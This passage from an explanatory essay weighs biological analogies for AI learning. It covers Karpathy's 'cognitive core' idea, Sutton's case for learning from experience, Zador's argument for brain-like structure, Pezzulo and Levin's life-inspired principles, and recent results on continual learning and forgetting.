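When Karpathy repeated the comparison to Patel in October, Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, because the model absorbs facts while also developing internal procedures for picking up patterns in whatever text it is given. He suspects that the facts hinder models by encouraging them to rely on memory, and he would like to remove them and keep a "cognitive core". This would be an artificial counterpart of the genomic bottleneck.

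In November, Karpathy's *The space of minds* contrasted animals with language models, which he calls ghosts, to explain the models' uneven abilities. It argues that animals need to be competent at many things because failing at any of them can be fatal. There is no such penalty for a language model that can't count the letters in a word, so its abilities depend on what its training happened to cover.

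This explains why healthy animals rarely lack an ability they need to survive. It doesn't explain human breadth as a whole, because human ancestors didn't need abilities like algebra to survive. The explanation also implies that developers could make a model's abilities more even by training it on a wider range of tasks, which is roughly what they have been doing.

### What recent results say about the dispute

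Language models now appear to adjust to surprises within a session, contrary to Sutton's claim. Astra could not have mastered ARC-AGI-3's games without revising its ideas as it played. It also began with pretraining on human text, which Sutton considers the wrong starting point.

His claim holds up better across sessions, because models keep little of what they learn. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies that a whole system can learn continually even if the model's parameters don't keep changing. For example, the system can save notes, though these are a poor substitute for practical skills.

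In practice, companies have combined the two approaches, using imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Nobody has yet built a system of similar breadth from experience alone, so his alternative remains untested at this scale.

### Design lessons from biology

Zador argues that a machine must have a brain-like structure to match human abilities, because those abilities are so specialised. He observes that planes fly faster than birds but can't swoop silently from a tree to catch a mouse. In 2019, he also noted that neural networks were nowhere near a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since become very good at language and reasoning without copying the brain's wiring, which is strong evidence against his claim for those two abilities. Physical skills may still be an exception.

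His best example of a useful lesson is the convolutional network, which looks for the same features in every part of an image. Its inventors borrowed the idea from the visual cortex. In 2020 Google researchers compared such networks with vision transformers, which have much less built-in structure specific to images. The transformers did worse when trained on about a million images but better when trained on 300 million. Built-in structure is therefore most valuable where data is scarce, as it is for robots.

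In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) draw lessons for AI from living bodies as well as brains. Researchers have produced tadpoles with eyes on their tails, connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain. The animals could still learn from what they saw, without any evolution to adapt them to the new arrangement. Pezzulo and Levin trace this flexibility to features such as bodies whose parts, down to single cells, solve problems of their own, and they recommend designing machines in the same way. Engineers would like machines to be this adaptable, but the tadpoles don't show that machines need living parts to achieve it. The paper offers principles rather than a system that outperforms existing ones. A company working on biologically inspired AI sponsors research in Levin's laboratory.

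Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, draws on evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in an organism's development produce new forms. He says current networks are "completely incapable" of adding new knowledge without destroying the old. When engineers train a network on one task and then another, the new training changes its parameters, and its performance on the old task often drops sharply. Mixing in old examples prevents this, but the store of examples keeps growing.

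"Completely incapable" is too strong. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that models that learned a new task by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than models that learned it equally well from worked examples. Sutton could fairly cite this as support for learning from experience. The same year, Google researchers introduced Hope, an experimental model whose parts update at different speeds, which they compared to how brains handle memory. It did better than standard designs of similar size on several language tests, but it was far smaller than leading models, and the tests did not measure whether it could learn a job over months.
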